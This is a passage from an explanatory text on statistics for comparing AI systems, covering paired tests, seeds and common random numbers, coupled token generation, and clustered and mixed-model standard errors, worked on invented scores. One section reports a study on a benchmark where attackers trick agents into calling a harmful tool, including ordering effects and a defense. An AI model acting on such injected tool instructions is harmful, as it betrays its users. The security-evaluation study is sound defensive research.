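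| Pairs | Paired cut-off | Unpaired cut-off | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.303 | 2.776 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.776 | 2.306 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.262 | 2.101 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 2.045 | 2.002 | 0.04 |

With ten pairs, almost any real correlation between the two systems' scores is enough to offset the degrees of freedom lost by pairing. The correlation must be much stronger with only three pairs, at least 0.58, and a noisy benchmark might not reach that.

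Some statisticians have advised against pairing in small experiments for this reason. Diehr, Martin and colleagues (1993), in *Breaking the Matches in a Paired T-Test for Community Interventions*, simulated health trials that match whole communities. They found that an unmatched design with an unmatched analysis had the most power when there were fewer than ten pairs and researchers did not know which characteristics to match on. Researchers who still prefer to match can gain power by ignoring the matches in the analysis.

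This advice probably doesn't carry over to most comparisons of AI systems. Two communities of similar size and income may still have quite different health outcomes, so matching them may produce little correlation. Two systems that face the same scenario are more like one patient taking both drugs. For the invented data, the unmatched analysis would raise the p-value from 0.016 to 0.57.

Diehr and colleagues also discuss a compromise, in which the researcher drops the pairing only if the matching "didn't work". An evaluator who uses such a rule should set it before seeing the scores, like any other choice of analysis.

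### Correcting the two-sample test instead

Zimmerman (2012), in *Correcting Two-Sample z and t Tests for Correlation*, tries to get the gain from pairing without losing degrees of freedom. The correction keeps the two-sample test, with its 2*n* − 2 degrees of freedom, and divides its *t* by √(1 − *r*), where *r* is the sample correlation. In effect, this puts the missing covariance back into the standard error.

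Zimmerman simulated 100,000 experiments for each combination of sample size and correlation, using normally distributed scores. With ten pairs, no true difference and a nominal 5% level, the three tests produced these false-positive rates:

| True correlation | Two-sample test | Corrected test | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.3 | 2.3% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 4.0% |

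The ordinary two-sample test's false-positive rate falls far below the nominal level as the correlation rises, and the corrected test's rate is above it throughout. The corrected test's excess is proportionally larger at the 1% level, where its false-positive rates are 1.9–2.3%.

Zimmerman attributes the excess to the sample correlation, which is unreliable when there are few pairs. Errors in *r* don't balance out, because the formula divides by √(1 − *r*). If the true correlation is 0.6, an estimate of 0.8 raises *t* by 41%, but an estimate of 0.4 lowers it by only 18%. Using the true correlation instead reduces the false-positive rate with ten pairs to 5.0–6.0%, but Zimmerman concedes that researchers rarely know this value in advance. The problem shrinks as the sample grows. With 100 pairs, the corrected test's false-positive rate stays close to 5%, but the extra degrees of freedom hardly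 matter at that size.

The corrected test detected more real differences. At a correlation of 0.6, it found the smallest simulated difference in 40% of experiments with ten pairs, compared with 29% for the paired test. Part of this advantage comes from its higher false-positive rate, since a more lenient test reports more differences, whether or not they are real.

The paired test's 4.0% is also suspicious. With normal data its false-positive rate should be exactly 5%, and 100,000 experiments are too many for chance to explain the gap. The simulation may contain an error such as dividing *s* by √9 instead of √10, which would give a rate of about 4.1% and make the paired test look weaker than it is.

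Zimmerman's formula also assumes that both systems' scores are equally spread out. In the invented data, Y's scores are more spread out than X's, and the formula omits the half of the remaining variance that comes from this difference. Dividing the two-sample *t* of 0.57 by √(1 − 0.98) therefore gives about 4.05, with a p-value below 0.001, which looks much stronger than the paired result. Using the actual spreads brings the standard error back to the paired test's 1.66 and *t* back to 2.95. The only remaining gain is the lower cut-off for 18 degrees of freedom, which would narrow the interval by about 7%, from 1.1–8.7 to 1.4–8.4.

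## Whether matching by trial number means anything

The paired t-test on the invented data matched runs by both scenario and trial index. Runs on the same scenario face the same difficulty, but sharing a trial index gives them nothing else in common unless the evaluator ties the index to something like the environment's random seed, a simulated user's script or a time slot on a shared server. Otherwise "trial 1" only means that a run came first, and the evaluator could just as well pair X's first run with Y's second.

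### Swapping the labels

Suppose the evaluator swaps Y's two trials within every scenario. No score changes, and each pair still shares a scenario.

| Scenario | Original differences | Differences after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 6 | 10, 4 |
| 2 | 3, 6 | 0, 9 |
| 3 | −1, 1 | 3, −3 |
| 4 | 12, 14 | 8, 18 |
| 5 | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |

The mean difference is still 4.9, but the standard deviation rises from 5.26 to 6.51, so *t* falls from 2.95 to 2.38 and the p-value rises from 0.016 to 0.041. Both results are significant at the 5% level, the second only narrowly. If X had led by 4.6 points with the same standard deviations, the result would have been significant only with the original labels.

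The evaluator can keep or swap the trial labels in each of the five scenarios, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible pairings. The original labels give the largest *t* of the 32, and swapping the labels in every scenario gives the smallest, because X and Y had their better run in the same trial in every scenario. If the trial numbers mean nothing, this happens by chance once in 32 times. It would be expected if both systems faced the same environment seed in each trial. The evaluator should decide between these explanations based on how they set up the runs, not on which pairing gives the lower p-value.

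Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls a model's repeated predictions on one question "interchangeable". Wang therefore estimates the variance as if every prediction of one model were paired with every prediction of the other on the same question. In the invented data, this gives four differences per scenario instead of two. The estimated variance no longer depends on the labels and lies exactly halfway between the variances for the original and swapped labels.

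| Pairing | Variance of a difference | *t* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 27.7 | 2.95 | 0.016 |
| All cross-pairs | 35.0 | 2.62 | 0.028 |
| Y's trials swapped | 42.3 | 2.38 | 0.041 |
| No pairing | 735.2 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The twenty cross-pairs improve the estimate of the variance but add no data, because they reuse the same twenty runs, with each run appearing in two pairs. An evaluator who entered them into a t-test as twenty independent differences would get *t* = 3.81 and a p-value of about 0.001. The cross-pair row in the table avoids this error by dividing the variance by ten rather than twenty.

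In the table, matching by scenario alone cuts the variance from 735.2 to 35.0. Matching by trial as well moves it up or down by only 7.3. On average, matching by trial makes no difference, because the noise in two independent runs is unrelated.

Relabelling also changes how often each system wins. With the original labels, X wins eight pairs and loses two, but after the swap it wins seven, loses two and ties one. Zhang (2026) warns about this in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, discussing studies that count how many tasks an agent gains or loses when it receives a new tool. Such counts depend on how the evaluator pairs the runs, so they don't show on what share of tasks the agent became worse on average.

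### What an evaluator can tie to a trial number

Zhang describes three ways to set up the two runs in a pair. They can be independent apart from the task, share a random seed, or branch from a recorded state. In a branching design, the evaluator saves the state partway through a task and lets each system continue from a copy. If the runs share a seed, the evaluator should report which sources of randomness the seed controls, and whether these include the environment and the model's server.

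*Externalise the Memory* (2026), a study of where an agent that acts in a physical or simulated world should store its experience, shows how to make the trial number meaningful. The two versions of the agent share a list of seeds, so episode *k* should start from the same arrangement of the world in both. The researchers check this by comparing fingerprints of the starting states. They use a paired test if the fingerprints match and an unpaired test if they don't, a rule they fixed before seeing the results.

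A shared seed may still leave much of the randomness uncontrolled. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of how agents maintain their memory, uses the same seed on the same machine for both halves of a comparison. This fixes the "world side" of a run, but the model's sampling on the server remains random, so a rerun with the same seed reproduces the world but not the score. Matching by trial can cancel luck in the world, such as an unusually hard starting state, but not the sampling noise.

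The same limit applies to simulated users. Two runs share the user's requests and replies if a script fixes them, but only the model's instructions if a language model improvises the user's part. A time slot links two runs only if they are interleaved on the same server.

### Common random numbers

Simulation researchers use the term *common random numbers* for giving two systems the same random draws. Someone comparing one fast checkout with two slow ones, for example, can send the same simulated customers to both at the same moments, so that any chance rush affects both designs. *Comparing System Configurations*, a textbook chapter on simulation, compares this to testing two work methods with the same worker, so that differences between workers can't affect the result.

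In one of the chapter's examples, two designs run for ten replications each with common random numbers. Their average costs are 50.88 and 48.66, a difference of 2.22. The paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.55, so the 95% interval is 1.83 to 2.61. The calculation is the same as for the ten pairs of X and Y, but here each replication number identifies a particular set of random draws. The chapter notes that simulation programs usually reuse the same draws unless the user prevents it. Runs of AI systems, however, share almost nothing unless evaluators arrange it.

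Sharing draws helps only if the same draw tends to help or hurt both systems. *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* notes that the technique works well in many simulations but has been proven to help in only a limited class of them. The paper extends this class using the conditions that event times are monotone and continuous in the draws. In the checkout example, monotone means that a longer service time never makes a later event happen sooner, and continuous means that a slightly longer service time delays later events only slightly.

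If both systems' scores rise with the random draw, subtracting matched scores cancels some of the noise or, at worst, none. To prove this, let *f*(*u*) and *g*(*u*) be the two systems' scores when the draw is *u*, and let *v* be a second, independent draw. The differences *f*(*u*) − *f*(*v*) and *g*(*u*) − *g*(*v*) can't have opposite signs, so their product is never negative. The average of this product is twice the covariance between the scores, so the covariance can't be negative either.

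If a high draw helps one system and hurts the other, common random numbers make the comparison noisier. Suppose the draw *u* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the two systems score *u* and 1 − *u*. The variance of the difference is 1/6 with separate draws and 1/3 with a shared draw, so sharing draws would require twice as many pairs for the same precision.

*Cord* (2026), a decoding method for a type of language model, scores several randomly drawn settings on the same prompt. Using the same token draws for two settings lowers the variance of their difference by 2Var(*m*(*u*)), where *m*(*u*) is the average score over all settings when the token draws are *u*. This amount can't be negative, so sharing draws never raises the variance. The guarantee holds because both settings come from the same distribution. It doesn't apply to X and Y, which are two particular systems.

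Pairing can help a great deal when the seed controls nearly all the randomness in a run. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained tax policies in an economic simulator with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The correlation between the paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and the training goal. Under one goal, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it.

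Sharma suggests that each seed steers learning toward one of a few kinds of tax policy, and that adding a basic income usually doesn't change which one. This is probably close to the best case for matching by seed, because the seed set the starting conditions, the events in the environment and the randomness in training, and the two versions differed in one policy instrument. Sharma tested a single simulator and warns that other systems may show no correlation or a negative one.

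### Sharing the sampler's noise

An evaluator who controls the decoder can apply common random numbers to the text itself. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, do this as follows:

1. Both models receive the same prompt and compute their token probabilities as usual.
2. The evaluator draws one random number for each token from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution. Both models use the same numbers.
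3. For each model, the sampler adds a token's random number to the logarithm of its probability.
4. The sampler outputs the token with the highest total.
5. The evaluator draws new numbers for the next token and repeats the process until both answers are complete.

Each model still produces every token with the same probability as it would on its own. Sharing random numbers changes only which outputs of the two models occur together, so the average scores and the expected difference stay the same. The method needs no extra computation, and PyTorch's standard sampler already adds Gumbel noise in this way. If the implementation keeps the draws aligned, giving both models the same seed is enough.

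Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, each a single token, and two models choose the right one with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7. The first model answers wrongly if the wrong token's random number exceeds the right token's by more than ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The second model's threshold is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If both models use the same random numbers, they disagree only when the difference falls between 0.41 and 0.85, which happens 10% of the time, compared with 46% when each model draws its own numbers.

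| | Separate noise | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead of the better model | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Better model alone is right | 28% | 10% |
| Weaker model alone is right | 18% | 0% |
| Variance of the difference | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Sharing the noise reduces the variance to a fifth, so a fifth as many pairs would give the same precision. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that the variance always falls when there are two possible single-token answers. For more than two such answers, their proof requires the two models' probabilities to be close enough. They concede that with two answers, an evaluator could skip sampling and calculate the expected difference directly from the probabilities. The reduction matters more for longer answers, where the evidence comes from experiments.

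In those experiments, the researchers asked models from the Llama family each question ten times with different seeds. On multiple-choice questions about computer science, sharing the noise between a 1-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter one reduced the number of samples needed to reach the same error by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for sufficiently similar models. On school mathematics and programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed copy of it also had positively correlated scores. Some less similar pairs had no positive correlation, and sharing the noise did not reduce the number of samples they needed.

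The method suits a developer who has retrained or compressed a model and wants to know whether its performance has changed. It is much less suited to comparing two companies' models, because the noise is tied to particular tokens and both models therefore need the same vocabulary. Corvelo Benz and colleagues could handle small differences in vocabulary by giving the missing tokens a probability of zero. When the vocabularies are quite different, they suggest converting both models to produce one character at a time, but the conversion relies on approximations that may change which model performs better.

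Sharing the noise also changes win rates, as the table shows. For two models in the two-answer case, the gap between the win rates stays the same, but a ranking of three or more models can change. The researchers had GPT-4o judge six Llama models' answers to 500 open-ended questions. With separate noise, the 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit compressed copy tied for first. With shared noise, only the original ranked first. An evaluator who reports win rates should therefore state whether the models shared noise.

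### Agents and hosted models

Shared sampling noise probably helps less when comparing agents. The tenth set of random numbers applies to the tenth token of both outputs, but once the outputs differ, the two models may be at different points in different sentences. Random numbers that favor the word "search" could then fit a sensible plan in one run and be irrelevant in the other. The continuity condition also fails, because a tiny change in one draw can lead an agent to open a different file.

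Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same coding agent often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. These runs didn't share sampling noise, so the study doesn't show how long runs that did would stay identical. But runs at temperature 0 also diverged, so sharing the noise wouldn't be enough to keep runs identical. Two different systems also start with different token probabilities, so they are likely to diverge at least as early as two runs of the same system.

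*Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) partly addresses this problem by renewing only a small part of the Gumbel noise at each token and reusing the rest. Two responses can then remain correlated even if similar passages occur at different positions. The method is meant to make a model's answers more consistent, and whether it would help in comparisons of long agent runs is an open question.

Randomness in the environment is easier to share, but the two systems' draws can also stop matching. Suppose a simulated search tool fails on 10% of calls and takes its random numbers from a single sequence. If X makes one extra call, its later calls use different numbers from Y's corresponding calls. The evaluator can prevent this by giving each source of randomness its own sequence and tying each draw to a particular event, such as the third call to the search tool. Even so, the third search may be crucial for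 X and irrelevant for Y.

With hosted models, the evaluator often can't control the sampling. Some providers offer no seed setting, and even when two companies do, using the same seed in both systems may not produce related draws. Wang calls fixing the seed "brittle" because it works only on exactly the same model. Coupled generation needs the models' next-token probabilities, which providers have but customers usually can't see in full. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that companies could use the method internally or share the probabilities with a testing platform.

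In a typical comparison of two hosted agents, it is therefore safest to assume that the trial number is unrelated to the models' sampling. If nothing in the environment depends on the trial number either, the evaluator can pair every trial of one system with every trial of the other in the same scenario, or average each system's trials within a scenario before subtracting. With either method, renumbering the trials doesn't change the result.

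### Why one fixed seed hides variation

Fixing a seed makes a result repeatable, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with another seed. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, measured this on Agent Security Bench, which tests whether an attacker can trick an agent into using a harmful tool. Each of its 400 cases gives the agent two harmless tools and one from the attacker. The benchmark's code keeps the tool names in a Python set, and Python reads them out in an order that depends on its hash seed. Python draws a new seed each time it starts, unless the user fixes it.

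The researchers ran seven open-weight agents on servers configured to give repeatable output. With the same hash seed, an agent's 400 results were identical every time. With a different seed, up to 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's results changed. Its overall rate of successful attacks varied by only 5 percentage points across five seeds, because most of the changes canceled out. For Gemma-3-27B, two seeds gave the same total although 7% of the results differed.

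The order of the tools accounted for all of this. In 5,439 comparisons, two seeds happened to put a case's tools in the same order, and the result never differed. The researchers couldn't isolate the effect of the seed in hosted models, because identical reruns changed 13.8% of the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Reusing one seed for every trial can also create false confidence. Suppose fixing the seed had made trial 2 an exact copy of trial 1 in the invented data. The ten differences would be 8, 3, −1, 12 and 1, each counted twice, and a t-test on them would give a p-value of 0.018, compared with 0.13 for the five distinct differences.

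Replacing a random order with a sorted one doesn't solve the problem. When Bounite and Iklassov sorted the tools by name, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 48.2% of cases, compared with 29.5% when they reversed the order. The attackers' tools all had names beginning with a capital letter, which sorts before lowercase letters, so the harmful tool always came first. This made agents that favor the first tool in a list look more vulnerable.

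Averaging over several randomly drawn orders estimates how the agent performs when the order is arbitrary, without depending on any one order. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average over twelve random orders was 38.1%, between the results for the two sorted lists. The scatter between orders also shows how uncertain the average is. Bounite and Iklassov calculate that the standard deviation due to order is about 1.3 percentage points for a single run of the 400 cases and about 0.5 for an average over eight orders.

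Both systems should then use the same list of random orderings. The researchers tested a defense that repeats the user's task after every tool result. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the attack success rate by 4.5 points under one hash seed and by 1.8 under another. When the defended and undefended agents used different sets of six orderings, the reduction was 3.2 points. This understated the effect, because even without the defense, the attack success rate happened to be 1.6 points higher on the defended agent's orderings than on the other six.

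In a final test, which the researchers planned in advance, both versions of the agent used the same eight new orderings. The defense reduced successful attacks under all eight, by 3.5 to 6.0 points, and by 4.8 on average. If the defense had no effect and each difference were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all eight going the same way would be 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. The researchers tested a second agent the same way and found no clear effect. Because they ran two tests, they corrected the probability to 0.016.

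## What counts as one independent observation

The paired t-test on the invented data gave a p-value of 0.016, but it assumes that the ten differences are independent. The ten pairs come from only five scenarios, and a scenario's peculiarities affect all its trials. In scenario 4, X led by 12 points in the first trial and 14 in the second. Perhaps that scenario requires a tool Y uses badly. If so, a third trial would probably show a similar gap, but the evaluator would learn little from it about a sixth scenario.

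The *unit of analysis* is what a test counts as one independent observation. The right unit depends on the claim. If the claim is about how X and Y compare on this kind of scenario in general, the unit is the scenario, and the evaluator has five observations.

### Averaging within scenarios

The simplest way to make the scenario the unit is to average the paired differences within each scenario before running the test.

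| Scenario | Paired differences | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 3, 6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | −1, 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 12, 14 | 13 |
| 5 | 1, −1 | 0 |

The mean of the five averages is still 4.9, and their standard deviation is 5.44. The standard error is 5.44/√5 = 2.43, so *t* = 4.9/2.43 = 2.02. With 4 degrees of freedom the cut-off is 2.776, so X's lead is no longer significant (the p-value is about 0.11). The 95% interval runs from −1.85 to 11.65, so the data are compatible with a small lead for Y.

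Miller likewise recommends averaging repeated answers to each question before calculating the standard error across questions. Calculating it from all the answers at once would treat answers to the same question as independent draws.

The ten-pair test produces too many false positives when it is used to support a general claim. Suppose X and Y are equally good on average over all scenarios of this kind, and their scores are normally distributed and vary as much as in the invented data. The ten-pair test would give a significant difference in about 13% of comparisons instead of 5%. With ten trials per scenario instead of two, the rate would rise to about 46%, because the test assumes that all fifty observations are independent, although they come from the same five scenarios.

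Statistical software doesn't prevent this mistake. *Common mistakes involving the (paired) t-test*, from an online textbook by Shravan Vasishth and colleagues, uses an experiment on how long people take to read two kinds of relative clause. Each of 42 people read eight sentences of each kind. A paired test on the raw data matches each person's eight reading times for one kind with their eight for the other, giving 336 differences and 335 degrees of freedom. Averaging each person's times first leaves 42 differences and 41 degrees of freedom. The mean difference is 102 milliseconds either way and the effect is still significant, but *t* falls from 4.00 to 3.11 and the confidence interval widens from 52–153 milliseconds to 36–169.

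### When the five scenarios are the whole target

Suppose a company will use one of the two systems for exactly these five tasks and wants to know which does them better on average. Other scenarios don't matter to the company, so the only uncertainty comes from run-to-run noise.

The two trials of each scenario let us estimate this noise. X's scores of 82 and 78 on scenario 1, for example, have a variance of 8. Averaged over the five scenarios, the variance between trials is 10.8 for X and 4.9 for Y. The difference between two independent runs contains the noise of both, so its variance is 10.8 + 4.9 = 15.7. The mean of ten such differences has a variance of 15.7/10 = 1.57 and a standard error of √1.57 = 1.25.

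The lead is now 3.9 standard errors. Each system contributes one degree of freedom per scenario, for a total of 10 if both systems are equally noisy, and the p-value is about 0.003. Allowing for different noise leaves about 8.8 degrees of freedom and raises the p-value to about 0.004.

| | Five scenario averages | Ten pairs | Run-to-run noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim it fits | Scenarios of this kind | Neither | These five scenarios |
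| Standard error | 2.43 | 1.66 | 1.25 |
| *t* | 2.02 | 2.95 | 3.91 |
| Degrees of freedom | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| p-value | 0.11 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 95% interval | −1.85 to 11.65 | 1.14 to 8.66 | 2.11 to 7.69 |

The ten-pair test fits neither claim. Its standard error includes the variation between scenarios, which is irrelevant to the company. The test also divides this variation by ten, as if the evaluator had sampled ten scenarios, so the standard error is too small for a general claim.

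### Separating the two sources of variance

With *S* scenarios and *K* trials of each, one formula covers both claims:

Var(mean difference) = scenario variation/*S* + run-to-run noise/(*SK*)

Scenario variation is the variance, between scenarios, of the true difference between the two systems. Run-to-run noise is the variance that randomness in both systems' runs adds to a single measured difference. The average of *K* measured differences in one scenario is the true difference there plus the average of *K* noise terms, so its variance is scenario variation + (run-to-run noise)/*K*. Averaging over *S* independent scenarios divides this variance by *S*. If the tested scenarios are the only ones of interest, the scenario variation term drops out.

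Both parts can be estimated from the invented data:

1. Run-to-run noise is 15.7, from the variance between trials, which doesn't depend on how they are numbered.
2. The five scenario averages have a variance of 29.55.
3. Noise accounts for 15.7/2 = 7.85 of this, because each average covers two trials.
4. The remainder, 29.55 − 7.85 = 21.7, is the estimate of scenario variation.

With these numbers, the formula gives 21.7/5 + 15.7/10 = 5.91, so the standard error of the five averages is √5.91 = 2.43. More trials reduce only the second term, so even with unlimited trials of these five scenarios, the standard error for a general claim would be √(21.7/5) = 2.08.

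The subtraction in step 3 is easy to forget, and omitting it can cause large errors when noise is high. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, using five answers per problem. Without the subtraction, the estimated question variation had a typical error of about 70%, and resampling the problems up to a total of 2,000 didn't fix it.

Some evaluators estimate the noise from the overall scores of full passes instead. X led by 4.6 points in the first pass and 5.2 in the second, which gives a standard error of 0.3, compared with 1.25 from the individual scenarios. With two passes, the estimate has one degree of freedom and depends mostly on chance. Wang simulated 100 questions with five answers each and found that the noise estimate from pass averages had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions. Extra passes would make the estimate more precise,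 but every pass uses the same scenarios, so differences between passes can't capture the variation between scenarios. Wang criticizes the 2026 paper on Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals on this kind of noise alone.

### The dispute over what the scenarios represent

Psychologists have argued since at least the 1960s about whether test materials are a sample or the whole population of interest. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticized researchers for testing a few words and drawing conclusions about language in general, although their statistics were valid only for those words. He called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Clark argued, as Edmund Coleman had before him, that a study of nouns and verbs has to treat its words as a sample, just as it treats its participants as a sample of people.

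The problem persisted in other fields. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reviewed 100 brain-imaging experiments and found 63 in which the researchers clearly meant to generalize beyond the pictures or words they had used. Westfall and colleagues then reanalyzed several data sets with a model that treats the stimuli as a sample. The standard method had inflated most test statistics by 50–200%.

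The simulations also show that the inflation is worst when many people all see the same few stimuli. With moderate variation between stimuli, the corrected effect was 17% smaller than the standard one when 16 people saw 64 stimuli, but 67% smaller when 64 people saw 16. Running many trials of a few scenarios creates the same problem.

Treating materials as a sample can also make a test miss real effects. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated language experiments and found that tests that accounted for variation among only the people or only the words could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. But the tests that accounted for both were very conservative when the words differed little.

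In AI evaluation, Miller agrees with Clark and assumes that the questions in a benchmark come from an unseen "super-population" of similar questions. Wang mostly agrees but allows exceptions, such as a driving test whose questions are public or a list of important open problems, where only run-to-run noise matters. Wang also gives an example in which the conclusion depends on whether the questions are treated as fixed or as a sample. Two systems with no run-to-run noise answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second is certainly better on these 100 questions. But a system with a 50% chance of answering each new question correctly would typically vary by about five correct answers from one set of 100 to another, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second system is better on other questions.

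In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, compares the two for some language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

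The main objection to the super-population is that evaluators rarely draw scenarios at random from a larger population. Field trials in economics have the same problem. In *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors*, de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2019) found that only one of the fifteen trials they surveyed had drawn its units from a larger population, so they treat the units in a trial as fixed. If an evaluator chose five tasks that happen to suit X, no standard error can correct for that choice.

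This objection is a reason for caution about general claims, but it doesn't justify using the smaller standard error to support them. X's lead ranged from 0 to 13 points across the five scenarios, and a prediction for a sixth must allow for at least that much variation. The scenario averages are therefore the better basis for a general claim, and the noise-only analysis is suitable when the scenarios tested are all the tasks of interest. The two analyses give very different p-values, 0.11 and 0.003, so the evaluator should state before seeing the scores whether the claim is about scenarios in general or only the ones tested.

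How much the choice matters depends on which source of variance is larger. Wang measured both over more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run-to-run noise usually exceeded variation between questions. On MATH500, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half the standard error due to noise. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth as large as the noise for two training runs that started from the same model.

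If these ratios held with two trials per question, the standard error for a general claim would be at most 22% larger than the noise-only standard error on MATH500, and about 3% larger for the two training runs. In the invented data it is 94% larger, because scenario variation (21.7) exceeds noise (15.7).

Wang's finding may not apply to an evaluator's own comparison. All of Wang's data are right-or-wrong scores, and the balance between noise and question variation also depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a set of questions about what short programs do, noise was larger than question variation at temperature 0.8 but smaller at 0.2.

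### Clustered standard errors

Scenarios can also be related, for example if three of them use the same code repository. Miller uses a *clustered standard error* for this, which allows observations within a group to be correlated. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For one of Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error on DROP was 1.34, compared with 0.44 when Miller treated the questions as independent. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, clustering raised the standard error by a factor of 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was 1.10.

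To calculate a clustered standard error, the evaluator subtracts the overall mean from each difference, adds up the deviations within each cluster and squares each total. The evaluator then adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum and divides it by the number of observations. When the differences within a cluster are similar, their deviations tend to have the same sign, which makes the cluster's total and the standard error larger.

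Repeated trials fit this method if each scenario is a cluster. In the invented data, the totals are 4.2, −0.8, −9.8, 16.2 and −9.8. Their squares sum to 472.8, so the standard error is √472.8/10 = 2.17. This is lower than the 2.43 from the scenario averages because Miller's formula is meant for many clusters and has no correction for having few. Multiplying by √(5/4) gives 2.43. Without this correction, and with the normal cut-off of 1.96, the interval would run from 0.6 to 9.2, making X's lead look significant.

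An evaluator who uses regression software also has to choose the right cluster. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar studied trials in which researchers pair up villages, treat one village in each pair and survey many people in both. The researchers usually cluster by village. The standard error can then be too small by a factor of about √2, and a test at the 5% level gives false positives up to 16.5% of the time. Clustering by pair brings the false positive rate back to 5%. When de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar applied this correction to 371 regressions from published trials, a third of the significant effects lost their significance.

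When comparing AI systems, a scenario corresponds to the pair of villages, and each system's trials on that scenario correspond to the people in one village. In the invented data, clustering by system within scenario gives a standard error of 1.54, while clustering by scenario gives 2.17.

### What mixed models add

A *mixed model* is a regression that estimates the average difference between the systems and the variances at each level. The evaluator enters all twenty scores and specifies that scenarios are a sample. For balanced data like these, a correctly specified model gives the same standard error (2.43) and degrees of freedom (4) as averaging first.

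The mixed-effects model is more useful when the data are incomplete or unbalanced. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, notes that it handles missing data better and doesn't require averaging. For example, if some scenarios have six completed trials and others have two, the model can account for the difference in precision. It can also compare more than two systems at once.

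Mixed models are most useful when two samples cross. In the reading experiments, both the people and the sentences are samples, and averaging over one hides its variation. Vasishth's textbook describes an effect that was significant after averaging over sentences (*t* = −2.13, p = 0.039). A mixed model that accounted for variation in both people and sentences gave *t* = −1.88, with a 95% interval that included zero. Trials of AI systems usually don't cross with scenarios in this way. Trial 1 of one scenario has nothing in common with trial 1 of another, so averaging within scenarios loses little.

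The evaluator also has to specify what can vary between scenarios in the model. A *random intercept* lets scenarios differ in difficulty, and a *random slope* lets the gap between the systems differ too. With only a random intercept, the model for the invented data gives a standard error of 1.68 and a p-value of about 0.011, which is the same error as in the ten-pair test. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives a short template with only random intercepts, but advises adding random slopes when the condition varies within items, unless the software can't fit them.

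This may explain why two analyses in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of published papers, gave such different p-values. An analysis of per-paper averages gave a p-value of 0.046 for the difference in correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2, while a mixed model of individual review comments gave one below 0.001. The researchers attribute the smaller p-value to greater statistical power, but their model had only a random intercept for each paper. If GPT-5.2 did relatively well on some papers and badly on others, the smaller p-value exaggerates the evidence.

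Leaving out a level can also make a comparison look less precise than it is. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. The first analysis included random effects for subjects but not for questions, so it ignored the pairing by question and gave a standard error of 0.0157. Adding random effects for questions reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a paired test.

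Five scenarios are too few to estimate scenario variation well. The estimate from the invented data is 21.7, with a 95% interval of very roughly 3 to 236. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, report that rules of thumb for the minimum number of groups differ by field: five to eight in ecology, 10–20 in psychology and 30–50 in sociology. They found no systematic analysis behind these numbers. Having few groups affects estimates of the average effect less. In the simulations of *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, having fewer than five groups did not necessarily increase bias in estimates of the average effect, but it could increase bias in estimates of the variance between groups.

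With few groups, the software may also estimate a variance as exactly zero, which is called a *singular fit*. If this happens to scenario variation, the model treats every trial as independent again. Mandujano Reyes ran into this problem with simulated data that did contain clusters, where the software set both variance components to zero. When a fit is singular, Oberpriller and colleagues recommend switching to a model that estimates a separate effect for each group. For two systems and five scenarios with equal numbers of trials, averaging the trials first is simpler and avoids the problem.

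### When scenarios are not the only sample

The variance formula needs more terms if the claim extends beyond the systems tested. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines claims about models instead of complete systems. A model may do well in one scaffold and badly in another, and the evaluator can reduce the resulting uncertainty only by testing more scaffolds, not by adding tasks.

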